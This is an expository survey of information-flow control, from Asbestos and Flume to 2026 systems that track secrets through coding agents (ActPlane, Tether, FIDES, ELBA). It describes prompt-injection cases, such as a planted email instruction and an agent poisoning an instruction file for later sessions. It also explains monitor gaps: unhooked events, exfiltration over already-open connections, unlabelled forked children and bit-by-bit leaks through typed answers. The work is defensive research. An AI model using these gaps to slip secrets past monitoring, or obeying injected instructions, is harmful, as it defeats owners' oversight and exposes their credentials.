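*Labels and Event Processes in the Asbestos Operating System* (Efstathopoulos, Krohn and colleagues, 2005) describes a system that raises a process's label to include the sender's whenever the process receives a message. A web server that handled many users would soon collect all their labels and be unable to reply to any of them. Asbestos therefore divides a server process into event processes, each with its own label and private memory for one user. A bug in the code that serves one user can then expose only that user's data.

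HiStar followed in 2006 and required each process to request changes to its own label, because automatic changes can leak information to other programs that can detect them. HiStar also has no all-powerful administrator account. Its kernel, which has fewer than 20,000 lines of code, checks the labels, while an unprivileged library outside the kernel provides most Unix functions.

On Linux, a malicious virus scanner could write private data to a temporary file, and the scanner's update program could then send it out. HiStar prevents this by requiring the scanner to accept a secrecy tag before it reads the user's files. The tagged scanner can't write anything that the untagged updater can read. The scanner has more than 40,000 lines of code, but only wrap, a 110-line program, can remove the tag, so the owner needs to check wrap and the kernel rather than the scanner.

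HiStar also lets an untrusted program raise its own label to read a secret it couldn't read before, but doing so places new restrictions on the program. *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar* contrasts this with capability systems, which have no equivalent.

In 2007, Flume brought similar controls to existing Linux and OpenBSD systems. Its reference monitor runs outside the kernel and handles most system calls for the processes it confines. Krohn and colleagues tested Flume on MoinMoin, a wiki with 91,000 lines of Python. MoinMoin checked permission to read pages in 41 places, so a programmer could easily forget one. Krohn and colleagues moved these decisions into a security module of about a thousand lines and changed about a thousand lines of the wiki. The code they used still had two known bugs that exposed private pages, but neither could reveal private data under Flume.

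### A process that reads a secret and loses the network

To run the web shop's checkout test under Flume, the owner could create a tag k and give `.env` the secrecy label {k}. Every process may use k+, but only the owner holds k−. The test starts with an empty label and a connection to the package registry.

| The test's request | Its secrecy label at the time | Flume's response |
|---|---|---|
| Open `.env` | empty | Refuses, because the test lacks k |
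| Add k while still connected | empty | Refuses, because the connection could carry the secret out |
| Close the connection, then add k | empty | Allows it, and the label becomes {k} |
| Open `.env` again | {k} | Allows it |
| Reconnect to the registry | {k} | Refuses, because the network's label is always empty |
| Write to a log with an empty label | {k} | Refuses |
| Write to a log labelled {k} | {k} | Allows it |
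| Remove k | {k} | Refuses, because the test lacks k− |

The test loses the right to send data out as soon as it accepts the tag, before it reads any of the key. It can still process the key in any way and pass the results to other processes tagged k, but those processes can't send them out either.

The test can't create the log in an unlabelled folder, because adding a file name to the folder would also pass on information. The MoinMoin wiki had a leak of this kind. If Bob tried to create a page called `ReasonsToFireBob` and failed, he learned that it already existed. Krohn and colleagues had to fix this before the wiki would work under Flume's rules.

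The owner can give both k+ and k− to a payment helper, like the one in the capability design, so that the helper can contact the payment company. The owner then has to make sure the helper sends payment requests only to that company, or the test could use it to send the key to someone else.

### TaintDroid

*TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2014; first presented in 2010) describes a modified version of Android that tracks data inside a program instead of restricting the whole process. The system marks data from sources such as the location sensor, the microphone and the address book. Each variable has 32 bits for marks, so the system can distinguish up to 32 kinds of data. When an app calculates a new value from marked variables, the result receives all their marks. An app can therefore read the user's location and still send unrelated data without raising an alarm.

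Enck and colleagues built TaintDroid to track data in the interpreter that ran Android apps, because tracking every machine instruction would have been too slow for a phone. Its marks are coarser elsewhere, with one set for the entire contents of each file or message between apps. When an app calls a system library written in machine code, TaintDroid lets the code run and then marks the result. When marked data reaches the network, TaintDroid records the app, the kind of data and the destination, but does not block the transfer.

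In 2010, Enck and colleagues ran 30 popular apps under TaintDroid. Fifteen sent the user's location to advertising servers, and 20 in all handled private data suspiciously. Permission lists could not have revealed this, because they show that an app may use the location but not where it sends it.

TaintDroid tracks only explicit flows. Enck and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious app could use implicit flows to avoid detection. They didn't try to track implicit flows, because a cautious analysis of existing apps would have marked far too much data as sensitive.

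### The cost, and why few people use these systems

The measured costs vary a great deal with the task.

| System | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | Memory for each stored web session | About 1.5 pages of 4 KB |
| Asbestos | Web requests handled with 10,000 stored sessions | About half as many as Apache, a standard web server |
| Flume | Wiki pages read per second | 18.8, compared with 33.2 without Flume (43% fewer) |
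| Flume | Wiki pages changed per second | 11.1, compared with 16.9 (34% fewer) |
| Flume | Delay added to most system calls | 35 to 286 microseconds |
| TaintDroid | Score on a processor benchmark | 32% lower with Android's just-in-time compiler, 18% lower without it |
| TaintDroid | Time to take a photograph | Less than 1% longer |

The original *TaintDroid* paper reported a 14% overhead on an earlier version. The comparison with Apache is somewhat unfair to Asbestos, since Apache didn't keep users' data apart in that test. The Flume wiki took about 40 milliseconds longer to respond to a request, which many small sites could accept.

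Slowness therefore seems a minor reason for the low uptake. Balliu, Schoepe and Sabelfeld write in *We are Family* that information-flow control offers formal guarantees "yet limited practical impact". Ching and colleagues blame the special languages and compilers that the finer-grained systems usually need. A company would have to rewrite its software and then keep its own compiler up to date with the original language. Their Rust library works with the standard compiler, but programmers still have to label their data and adapt their code.

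Operating-system-level controls spare programmers most of that work but break some ordinary functions. HiStar doesn't record when someone last read a file, because that record would pass on information. The Flume version of MoinMoin lacked the search index and page counters because they write information about private pages to shared files. Krohn and colleagues could have restored these functions with special declassifiers, but each would have added code that had to be trusted.

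Information-flow control can be built into a programming language or an operating system, and each approach leaves different gaps. *Laminar*, a 2009 paper on a system that combines the two, reports that language-level controls give no guarantees about files and network connections, while operating systems are inefficient at tracking data through a program's internal structures.

### Leaks that labels miss

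A labelled process can still leak data through a covert channel, such as the load it puts on the machine. Krohn and colleagues assume that programs on a Flume machine don't do this. They write that all existing decentralised systems have such timing channels, and that designers can reduce but not eliminate them, particularly on networked machines.

Labels can leak information. In Asbestos, a process with a secret can send a message to one of two helpers that regularly report to an outsider. The message raises that helper's label, which blocks its reports, and the outsider learns one bit from which helper went silent. Krohn and Tromer argue in *Noninterference for a Practical DIFC-Based Operating System* that this weakness is inherent in the design of Asbestos. Flume avoids it by making processes request label changes.

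Labels also apply only within the system that enforces them. If an app sends marked data to a server and the server sends it back, TaintDroid treats the reply as new, unmarked data. It would treat replies from a hosted language model the same way. An administrator's process running outside Flume can open the underlying files directly and bypass every label.

Finally, someone has to label the data correctly. In TaintDroid, Enck and colleagues initially marked the whole subscriber number on a phone's SIM card as private. Android used the country and network codes in that number to configure many other things, so the mark spread to large amounts of harmless data, and they had to stop marking the number for their study. Missing labels leave secrets unprotected. If the web shop's owner labels `.env` but has also pasted the payment key into a deployment script, the system will treat the key in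 the script as public and let any program send it anywhere.

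## Can the operating system follow data through an agent's commands and files?

Flume and HiStar could follow a secret through processes and files, but HiStar was a separate operating system and Flume had to run programs under its own monitor. In 2026, several research groups built similar tracking for ordinary Linux machines that run coding agents. They used eBPF, a feature that lets a privileged user load small programs into the Linux kernel. Each program attaches to a hook, a point the kernel reaches when a certain event happens, such as a process opening a file. *AgentSight* (2025), which describes an earlier tool for monitoring agents, recommends eBPF because the kernel checks that each program will finish and use memory safely.

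### The payment key, event by event

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose rules connect a source, such as a file, to an operation, such as opening a network connection. The web shop's owner could declare any file matching `**/.env` a source of the label "key". A second line would block every process with that label from connecting to any host except the payment company's. The owner would also give the label "agent" to everything the agent starts.

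Labels spread in five ways. A new process gets its parent's labels (fork) and keeps them when it loads a different program (exec). A process that reads a file gains the file's labels, and a file gains the labels of any process that writes to it. A network connection passes the process's labels to the other end.

Suppose the agent runs the checkout test and later runs a script that summarises the log and tries to contact the package registry. The file `.env` has the label "key" throughout.

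| Event | Agent's shell | Checkout test | `logs/test.log` | Report script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The shell starts the test | agent | agent | | |
| 2. The test reads `.env` | agent | agent, key | | |
| 3. The test connects to the payment company (allowed) | agent | agent, key | | |
| 4. The test writes the failed request to the log | agent | agent, key | agent, key | |
| 5. The test ends, and the shell starts the report script | agent | | agent, key | agent |
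| 6. The script reads the log | agent | | agent, key | agent, key |
| 7. The script tries to connect to the registry (refused) | agent | | agent, key | agent, key |

The script never opened `.env`, and the owner had written no rule about the log. A sandbox with path rules would have allowed the connection if the registry was on its list of allowed hosts.

ActPlane stores a set of labels as a 64-bit number, with one bit per label. If "agent" is 01 and "key" is 10, the log's labels are 11. When the script reads the log, the kernel combines the script's 01 with the log's 11 using a bitwise OR, which gives 11. At step 7, the kernel only has to check whether the script's "key" bit is on, not search a history of earlier events.

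### Rules that an agent can add but not remove

A rule in ActPlane has one of three effects. `notify` sends the agent a message and lets the operation go ahead, `block` refuses the operation before it happens, and `kill` ends the process after the operation. The payment key needs `block`, because with `kill` the process may already have sent the key by the time the kernel ends the process.

Rules can also depend on the order of events. A project might forbid the agent to commit its changes unless the tests have passed since the last edit. Zheng and colleagues designed ActPlane largely for rules of this kind, which they found in the instruction files that projects write for their agents. They collected 84 such files from 64 popular projects and extracted 1,361 policies. Most were too vague to enforce as written. For example, a kernel can't enforce "Run the full test suite" until someone specifies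 the command. The agent can usually supply it, so ActPlane lets agents write rules themselves.

An agent that can write rules might also loosen them, so ActPlane puts each set of rules in a policy domain, which covers a process and its descendants. A child domain inherits all its parent's rules and may add more, but it can't remove or weaken the inherited ones. The web shop's owner would load the rule on the key before starting the agent, and the agent then couldn't change it. A privileged process must load ActPlane, as with SELinux and AppArmor.

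When a rule matches, ActPlane also gives the model the reason, for example that it must run the tests before committing. An ordinary sandbox returns only an error.

### The test on 190 traces

Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on 38 rules from 15 projects. For each rule, an agent wrote five traces, which are records of realistic coding sessions. Two traces obeyed the rule and three broke it, one directly through a tool call, one through a script and one through a supporting file that looked harmless from outside. The researchers replayed each trace and let the agent under test continue for up to five more steps. A language model then judged the outcome correct if the system left a compliant trace alone, or if it caught a violation and the agent learned of it and could try to comply.

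The evaluation compared ActPlane with three systems that check tool calls: pattern matching, a language model that approves or blocks each call, and FIDES, the label-tracking system from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. It also tested ActPlane without its explanations.

| System | Correct outcomes | Violations handled correctly (of 114) | Compliant traces wrongly disturbed (of 76) |
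|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching on tool calls | 45.3% | 38 | 28 |
| Language-model filter | 48.4% | 44 | 28 |
| FIDES | 48.9% | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 53.7% | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 86 | 18 |

All the systems did about equally well on direct violations. ActPlane did better than the others on the scripts and the supporting files, where the forbidden step happened inside a process that the tool-call checks couldn't observe. Those checks caught almost nothing on the supporting files.

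The large gap between the last two rows has little to do with secrecy. ActPlane detected 88 of the 114 violations with explanations and 86 without them, but the judge gave credit only when the agent learned that it had broken a rule. That makes sense for a rule about running tests, because the owner wants the agent to go back and run them. If the kernel blocks a payment key from leaving, the key is protected whether or not the agent understands why.

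ActPlane also blocked or issued a warning on almost a quarter of the compliant traces. In 17 of those 18 cases, the rule was too broad. The figure was much lower without explanations, probably because the judge was instructed to count any visible warning on a compliant trace as an error.

The results also call for caution because Zheng and colleagues built the benchmark themselves and used the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, as both the agent under test and the judge. They did check 50 random judgements by hand, along with those the judge had flagged, and agreed with all of them. ActPlane scored 77.4% in a repeat with a different model. When they showed the rule-writing agent the 28 violations that ActPlane had handled wrongly and let it revise its rules, ActPlane handled 26 of them correctly. That is encouraging about the rule language, but the revised rules were tested on violations the agent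 had already seen.

Few of the 38 rules concern secrets. The rules came from a pool of 607 policies that a kernel could enforce. Of the operations those policies restrict, 60% are running a program, 37% are writing a file, and less than 1% are network operations. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that kernel tracking catches indirect actions, but weak evidence that it stops leaks.

A second experiment, closer to the web shop's problem, used OpenAgentSafety, a set of 361 tasks that ask an agent to do something harmful, such as sending out credentials. Without ActPlane, the agent did harm in 106 of them. ActPlane stopped 78 of the 106, but it also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had handled safely on its own. Another agent had written the rules for each task from the task's description, which often indicated which files or commands to restrict. The description would not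 provide that information for an injected instruction that turns up halfway through a job.

The tracking itself adds little overhead in normal use. With 32 rules loaded, a replayed agent session took 1.9% longer and a build of the Linux kernel took 6.5% longer. With 100 rules, the overhead was at most 8.4%. No rule fired during these measurements.

### Events without a hook

The kernel handles every file access and network request, but an eBPF program runs only where it has a hook. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) measured this gap by running a fixed set of 15 actions under ActPlane and comparing its records with those of an independent sensor in the kernel. ActPlane checked seven actions and refused one of them. The other eight, which it did not check, were seven tool calls and a message sent over UDP, a network protocol that needs no prior connection. The version tested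 also loaded on only one of three Linux kernels.

*ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) identifies a gap that is more serious for the payment key. ActPlane checks a process when it opens a connection but not when it sends data over one that is already open. A malicious package could connect to the registry first, then read `.env` and send out the key. Flume prevented this by refusing the secrecy label to a process that still had a connection.

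ContractWarden closes it by checking network use when a process creates a socket (its endpoint for communication), when it connects and when it sends. For each listed file, a person chooses one of three settings. "Allow" adds no restriction, "deny" refuses access, and "no egress" lets a process read the file but cuts it off from the network. The restriction spreads through child processes, files, pipes and local sockets. The "no egress" setting comes close to the owner's second aim of letting programs use the key without letting it leave. It is too strict for the web shop, though, because ContractWarden can't make an exception for one destination, so the checkout test could read the key but not send it to the payment company.

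ContractWarden passed all 570 runs of 19 security tests. ActPlane, run once on each test, passed nine and failed three. On the other seven, it gave partial or different results or didn't support the feature being tested. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that they derived the 19 tested properties from the aims of their own system, ContractWarden, so the results don't rank the two systems fairly.

They also measured much higher overhead than the ActPlane team did. On a physical machine, ContractWarden added 36% to 62% to the running time of a program that only opened, read and closed files, and ActPlane added 137% to 179%. In a virtual machine, ContractWarden added 12% to 13% and ActPlane added 33% to 61%. These results are compatible with the 1.9% above, because the delay for each file is small. ActPlane with 100 rules raised the time to open a file from 0.58 to 13.4 microseconds, which is hardly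 noticeable in a session where the agent waits several seconds for each reply from the model. An owner is more likely to notice the delay in a build that opens hundreds of thousands of files.

### Does a fresh subprocess lose its labels?

Zheng and colleagues propose a remedy for label creep, writing that "spawning a fresh subprocess clears inherited labels". But their own propagation rules give every new process its parent's labels.

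Taken literally, the remedy would remove the protection. When a process forks, the child starts with a copy of the parent's memory. A malicious package could read `.env` and then fork a child that has the key in memory but no label, and the child could send the key anywhere.

The advice makes more sense if the new process comes from a parent that never read the secret. The report script in the table started without the "key" label because the shell never had that label. The shell had not read `.env`, and the test's labels did not pass up to it when the test ended. If the shell had read the log, every later command would have started with the label.

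The new process may instead start in a domain where the rule's author has cleared the label. ActPlane lets authors do this for their own rules, but nobody in a lower domain can clear a safety label inherited from above. The agent could clear labels it created for its own bookkeeping, but not the owner's label on the key. Both readings fit the rest of the design, and the paper doesn't specify which is correct, so an owner should test the behavior with a fake key before relying on it.

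ActPlane's rule language also supports a simple form of declassification, in which the owner names a program that may remove a label. The program that cleans the web shop's logs could have this right. The payment helper would need it too in any system that tracks local sockets. The helper reads `.env`, so its reply would otherwise pass the label to the checkout test, even if the reply contained only "payment refused". None of the 607 policies used declassification. ContractWarden has no way to lift the restriction during a task. Cui and colleagues argue that lifting it should require a trusted mechanism outside the task's control, which they have not yet built.

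### Recording where data went

An owner may also want to know afterwards how a key ended up in a file. Records of which processes and files influenced which others are called provenance. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, present a system that collects them in the kernel without blocking anything. It starts with a mark on the agent's process and spreads it by four rules:

1. A child process inherits its parent's mark, and a process keeps the mark when it loads a new program.
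2. A marked process that writes to a file marks the file.
3. A process that reads a marked file becomes marked.
4. When a marked child process ends, its parent becomes marked.

Agent-Warden attaches a file's mark to its inode, which renaming doesn't change, so a renamed file keeps its mark. A copy has a new inode, but the copying program has to read the marked file and write the new one, so the second and third rules apply the mark to the copy.

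In the main test, a script started by the agent wrote a temporary file, and another command renamed it. An unrelated monitoring program later read the renamed file and wrote to its own log. Agent-Warden recorded the whole chain. Langfuse, a tool that logs the events an agent's software reports, did not trace the data past the file. Cui and colleagues repeated the test 30 times with each of two versions of Agent-Warden on each of two kinds of processor, and the tracking worked every time. It added between 0.2% and 3.5% to the running time of a workload that created many processes and files.

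The fourth rule shows why a design that works well for recording can work badly for blocking. It preserves the link when a short-lived helper exits, even if the parent used nothing from it. Someone investigating a leak can ignore an unnecessary link. But in the web shop, a blocking system with this rule would give the "key" label to the agent's shell as soon as the first checkout test ended, and every later command would lose access to the registry. ContractWarden, from largely the same team, doesn't pass restrictions up to the parent this way.

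Agent-Warden has only one mark, which indicates that the agent had some influence, so it can't distinguish the log with the payment key from any other file the agent produced. It also misses data that passes through pipes, sockets or memory-mapped files (files that programs read as if they were part of their own memory). A file's mark disappears when the computer restarts, or when the kernel drops its in-memory copy of the file's inode to free space.

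*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attaches a separate label to each exchange with the model, so the record can show which request led to an action. In one case, an agent wrote a malicious instruction into a project's instruction file, and an agent in a later session followed it. The label on the file connected the two sessions. To keep labels from spreading without end, AgentLoupe gives each independent prompt a new label and stores a link to the old one. It added at most 8% to the running time in three tasks. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often the labels make false connections or miss real ones, which an investigator would need to know before blaming a particular request.

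### Sources chosen by path

ActPlane still uses a path pattern to identify the secret. As with a deny list, `**/.env` misses `.env.production`, and log entries and Git history from before tracking began have no label either. But the owner now has to identify only the original files, because one correct pattern covers every log, bundle and temporary copy that later processes make, provided the data moves through events with hooks.

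The labels are also coarse. Suppose the test runner opens `.env` just to look up the port the shop's server uses. It gets the same label as a program that read the payment key, because the kernel records that a process read the file but not what it did with the contents. Everything the runner writes afterward also gets the label, including screenshots and timing reports. Zheng and colleagues chose this design because tracking individual bytes, though more precise, would be too slow to leave on for a whole session.

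### The harness has to reach the model

In the trace above, a script read the log. Usually the agent would open it with its file reader, which is part of the harness. That creates a difficulty the script avoided, because the harness would gain the "key" label just before it has to send the context to the model provider.

If the owner's rule applies to the harness, the kernel refuses any new connection to the provider and the agent stops working. ContractWarden would stop the agent even if the connection was already open. The owner could make an exception for the provider in ActPlane, but the key would then leave the machine. The harness would also keep the label and pass it to every command it started afterwards. If the owner excludes the harness from tracking, the label goes no further than the process that read the file. The model could then write the key into its next command, and the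 kernel would have no record linking the new process to `.env`.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by giving the agent's context its own label. Tether runs each command in a temporary layer over the real disk and records the command's calls to the kernel. A proxy holds each network request until Tether has checked it. If the command breaks no rule, Tether applies its changes to the disk; otherwise, it discards them. For example, Tether lets an agent upload a harmless report but refuses the identical command after the agent has copied a secret file over the report.

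When a program copies data from one file to another, Tether labels the new file but doesn't change the context's label. That label rises only when a command prints something, because printed output goes to the model. For the first aim, an owner can therefore write a rule that lets programs read `.env` but keeps anything labelled secret out of the context. This is nearly the rule Roy wanted for the physics solver.

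On two sets of coding tasks, Tether blocked every attack whose steps it could trace and wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of the harmless runs. The attack result excludes attacks through databases and background services, which Tether can block but can't trace in detail. It also excludes harmful actions that break no data-flow rule.

The web shop would still have trouble, because Tether doesn't track which bytes a program prints. The checkout test reads `.env` and then prints "1 test failed". Tether treats this as the agent reading `.env`, so the strict rule refuses the command and the agent never sees the result. By then, the proxy may already have forwarded the trial payment, which no one can reverse. Sending the output to a file doesn't help, because the file gets the label too. Roy's compiler would fail the same way as soon as it printed an error message.

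The owner would have to trust some program to remove the key from the output and lower the output's label. Sistla and colleagues left out this step, called declassification, because their test policy didn't need it, and they say it would be easy to add. Without it, the owner must either hide the test's output from the agent or relax the rule and let the agent's context take the secret label. In the second case, Tether adds that label to whatever the agent writes next, even a corrected spelling in the shop's help page, because a record of kernel calls doesn't show which parts of its context the model used.

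## Can labels be tracked through the language model itself?

The corrected spelling on the help page probably doesn't depend on the payment key in the log. A tracker can't confirm this by examining the model the way it would examine a program, because no code describes how a model turns its context into an answer.

The safe assumption is that everything the model writes carries the join of all the labels in its context, a label that can only rise as the conversation goes on. *AgentKernel* (2026), which describes an operating system for agents, calls this approach sound but impractical for interactive work, because each session ends up with one label. AgentKernel instead labels individual items in the agent's memory. However, an attacker who obscures a text's origin may cause it to receive a label that is too low.

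### How FIDES checks a tool call

FIDES, the system from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, keeps the safe assumption but reduces what the model reads. Microsoft's researchers designed it for assistants that handle email, calendars and payments. Each label has two parts: the set of people who may read the data, and whether the data is trusted. A tool call goes like this:

1. The harness labels its own instructions and the user's request as trusted and public.
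2. It sends the conversation to the model and gives the reply the join of the labels on everything the model received.
3. If the reply requests a tool call, the request and its arguments get the same label. Ordinary code then checks them against a policy.
4. If the request passes, the harness runs the tool. It labels the result with the join of the request's label, the arguments' labels and the labels of all data the tool may read.
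5. The result joins the conversation, and the conversation's label rises to match.

The trusted-action policy allows a call with real consequences, such as a bank transfer, only if nothing untrusted influenced it. The permitted-flow policy lets the agent send data only to people who are allowed to read it. If only Ana and Ben are allowed to read a file, the agent can't post its contents in a chat that includes Dev.

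An owner can use either policy alone. With only the permitted-flow policy, an injected instruction can still misdirect the agent, but the agent can send data only to permitted readers. With only the trusted-action policy, the agent can send secret data to outsiders as long as no untrusted text has influenced it, on the assumption that the user intended the release.

FIDES formally guarantees explicit secrecy, so it doesn't prevent an outsider from learning something by observing which tools the agent calls and in what order.

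### Hiding results from the model

If every result went into the context, one untrusted email would stop the agent from taking any further trusted action. FIDES therefore compares the label on each part of a result with the context's label. If the part's label is more restrictive, the harness stores that part in a variable and puts only the variable's name in the context. For example, the context might include an email's arrival time but have variable names in place of its subject and body.

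The model can still use a variable as an argument in a later tool call. The harness inserts the variable's contents just before running the tool, so the request stays trusted even though one argument is not. A policy can then require a message's recipient to be trusted but allow its text to be untrusted.

Some tasks require a model to read the hidden text. For these, FIDES provides a quarantined model that has no tools. The main model, called the planner's model, sends it a question and the names of some variables, and the harness puts the answer in a new variable. Simon Willison proposed this division in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern. According to *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, the CaMeL system combines similar ideas with a planner that writes code.

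The planner sometimes needs the content of an answer to decide what to do next. It can have the harness reveal a variable, but this normally raises the context's label. FIDES can limit the harm by restricting the answer to a type, such as yes/no or one item from a list. The software that generates the quarantined model's text then permits only words that fit the type.

FIDES records the answer's type in the label because the type limits how much information the answer can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, a choice among three items carries at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits, and free text has no fixed limit. A policy can allow the agent to act after seeing an untrusted yes or no, since one bit can't contain an instruction.

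In one published example, a user asks the agent to book a particular Paris hotel if its rating is above 4. The quarantined model reads the reviews and answers "true". The planner reads only that word and makes the booking. Someone who planted false reviews could change the answer but could not make the agent send money to a stranger.

This protection is weaker for secrets than for trust. The join of two yes-or-no types is still yes-or-no, so the label doesn't record how many questions the planner has asked. A hostile planner could ask about the payment key one bit at a time and rebuild it. An owner who relied on restricted answers to protect a key would also need to limit how many answers the planner can get.

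The quarantined model doesn't hide data from the model provider either. FIDES assumes that attackers can't observe what the harness sends to a model or receives back. If the quarantined model runs on a provider's servers, the harness sends the hidden log there as soon as the planner queries it. An owner who wants to keep the key from the provider has to run that model locally or prevent the planner from ever querying the variable that holds the log.

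### Summarising three emails

Suppose the user asks the agent to summarise the three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the mailbox to a stranger. The basic planner below tracks labels and enforces the trusted-action policy but doesn't use variables.

| Step | Basic planner | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Read the emails | The emails enter the context, which becomes untrusted | The harness puts the emails in variable A, and the context stays trusted |
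| Write the summary | The planner's model writes it | The quarantined model reads A, and its summary goes into variable B |
| Send the summary | The harness refuses, because the request came from an untrusted context | The harness inserts B and sends it to the colleague |

With FIDES, the planted instruction never reaches the model that chooses tools. It still reaches the quarantined model and could spoil the summary, for instance by making it empty. The owner could require the message text to be trusted too, but that would also block accurate summaries of untrusted emails.

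If the colleague is Ben and he isn't allowed to read one of the emails, a strict permitted-flow policy would block the summary from being sent to him. Microsoft's researchers used a looser rule for messages in their experiments, which allowed such a message if the request came from a trusted context. Under that rule, Ben would get the summary because the user had asked for it.

### What the AgentDojo tests measured

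The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office, a travel service, a bank and Slack. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 36 injection tasks, in which planted text tries to make the agent do something for an attacker. With OpenAI's GPT-4o and no policies, 152 injections succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES. With policies on, none succeeded against either. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but the researchers checked them and found no real injection.

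The policies therefore provided the security, and the variables helped the agent get more done under them. With OpenAI's o1 model and policies on, the planners completed these shares of the ordinary tasks:

| Planner | Office | Travel | Bank | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% | 44.4% |
| Variables, but no quarantined model | 26.0% | 4.0% | 33.8% | 17.1% | 20.2% |
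| FIDES | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% | 60.8% |

FIDES's reported advantage of 16% is a difference of 16 percentage points between the averages. With GPT-4o, the difference was 8 points. The basic planner did better on the travel tasks because many of them use tools that the policies allow even in an untrusted context. The middle row shows how much FIDES gains from the quarantined model, since hiding data doesn't help much if no model can read it.

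These tests are better evidence about injection than about secrecy, because the researchers hid untrusted data but never hid data for being secret. They also didn't restrict the quarantined model's answers by type. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, but an owner has no such list of future attacks.

In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) tested four newer models on AgentDojo's Slack tasks: Anthropic's Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and OpenAI's GPT 5.4. All four resisted all 105 attacks without any policies. This doesn't make policies unnecessary, because attacks improve too. They cite GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, which consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences.

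They therefore simulated the worst case, in which the model treats the attacker's words as its task. Whenever an agent received text with a planted instruction, their software replaced the agent's task with that text. They ran the 105 combinations of task and attack seven times for each model, with and without label policies.

| Model | Injections stopped, no policies | Injections stopped, policies on | Tasks completed, no policies | Tasks completed, policies on |
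|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 57.8% | 100% | 71.2% | 47.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 62.6% | 100% | 75.8% | 42.4% |
| GPT 5.4 | 84.5% | 100% | 75.9% | 46.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 73.5% | 100% | 67.2% | 40.0% |

This is a stronger test of label policies than the original attacks, because the result doesn't depend on the model recognising the injection.

### A shell may read almost anything

FIDES labels a tool's result according to what the tool may read. This works well for a tool that reads one mailbox. A general shell may read nearly every file on the machine, so its output must carry the join of all their labels. If any of those files is secret and any is untrusted, the output is labeled both secret and untrusted, even if the command only printed the date.

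The same rule covers what a tool can write. After a call, FIDES gives the result's label to all the data the tool could have changed. If a shell can write anywhere in the web shop's project, one command would label every file there secret and untrusted, so even the file reader would then return only data with the worst label.

Variables don't help much to keep a coding agent's context trusted. The planner could store the output of the checkout test in a variable, unread, and ask the quarantined model whether the test passed. But to fix a failure, the planner has to read the error message and the code around it, which makes its context untrusted. In the AgentDojo tests, the policies let an agent create or delete a file only from a trusted context.

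A harness usually can't supply a better label, because it has no record of what the command read. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reproduces one harness's description of its shell tool, which warns the model that the harness "does NOT track which files the shell touched" and advises it to check Git afterwards. Git can list the files a command changed but not those it only read. The same harness does record what the agent opens with its file reader.

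One remedy is to reduce what the shell may read. If a sandbox hides `.env`, blocks the network and exposes only the project, the output's label need only be the join of the project's labels. The output may then be public, though it is still untrusted if the project contains other people's packages. The alternative is to get the label from a lower-level system like Tether, which records the files each command opened. FIDES had no such source in the ActPlane comparison, where kernel tracking did better on indirect violations.

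### Typed programs instead of shell commands

Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by taking away the shell. In their system, ELBA, the agent acts by writing short programs in Haskell, where a program's type declares what effects it may have. A function whose type allows it only to return a number can't also delete a file. The developer chooses the type the agent's program must have, and the compiler checks the program before it runs. If the check fails, the model gets the error message and tries again.

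ELBA's simplest example is an agent that compiles bibliographies and may use only entries from DBLP, a database of computer-science publications. The developer gives it a function that fetches an entry and marks it as trusted, and another that adds trusted entries to a file. The agent can sort and filter the entries freely, but it cannot mark its own entries as trusted. In 100 tasks, an ordinary agent with web search got the authors, year or DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) wrong in 19 of 1,002 citations. ELBA's agent made no such errors in 925 citations.

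For information-flow control, ELBA uses an existing Haskell library called LIO. Each running program has a label that rises as the program reads data, much like the label on a FIDES conversation. LIO blocks any write that would break the flow rule. It checks writes at run time because the labels may depend on what the program reads.

LIO can also run part of a program separately, let that part's label rise and return its result in a sealed form. The main program can pass the result on without opening it, so its own label doesn't change. An agent can start a subagent this way to read untrusted messages and draft a reply. Unlike FIDES's quarantined model, the subagent can use tools, and LIO checks each call against the subagent's current label. For example, the subagent could look up a name in a staff directory while writing the reply, if the policy allows it.

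The compiler rarely hindered the models, which needed an average of 0.13 retries per run. Only 0.26% of runs failed because the model never produced a valid program.

Each ELBA function has known inputs and effects, so nobody has to assume that every call could have read the whole disk. But software projects depend on compilers, test runners and package managers written in other languages. The developer can't tell from a Haskell type which files the web shop's checkout test opens. If the developer gave the agent a function that runs the test, someone would have to label its output, which is the same problem as with shell commands. Zhou and colleagues tested messaging and bibliography tasks, not work on existing software projects, and they describe operating-system sandboxes as complementary to their approach.

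In ELBA, everything a subagent writes still carries the labels of everything it has read, so ELBA doesn't make tracking through the model more precise. Prudentia, which extends FIDES, instead lets the user endorse untrusted data as the agent works.

### Measuring what the model used

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, sorts label tracking in agent systems into three approaches: putting data in variables, running the model several times, and asking a model to inspect the record of a run. *GIF* (2026) describes such systems as mostly tracking data "around the model rather than through it". A more precise method would measure which parts of the context influenced an output, so that the output could keep only the labels of those parts.

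Removing part of the context and running the model again can show whether that part influenced the output, but this method can miss the influence of information that appears more than once. Suppose the payment key is in both the test log and a configuration file the agent has read. Removing either one leaves the other copy, so the output stays the same and neither source appears to have influenced it, even if the output contains the key.

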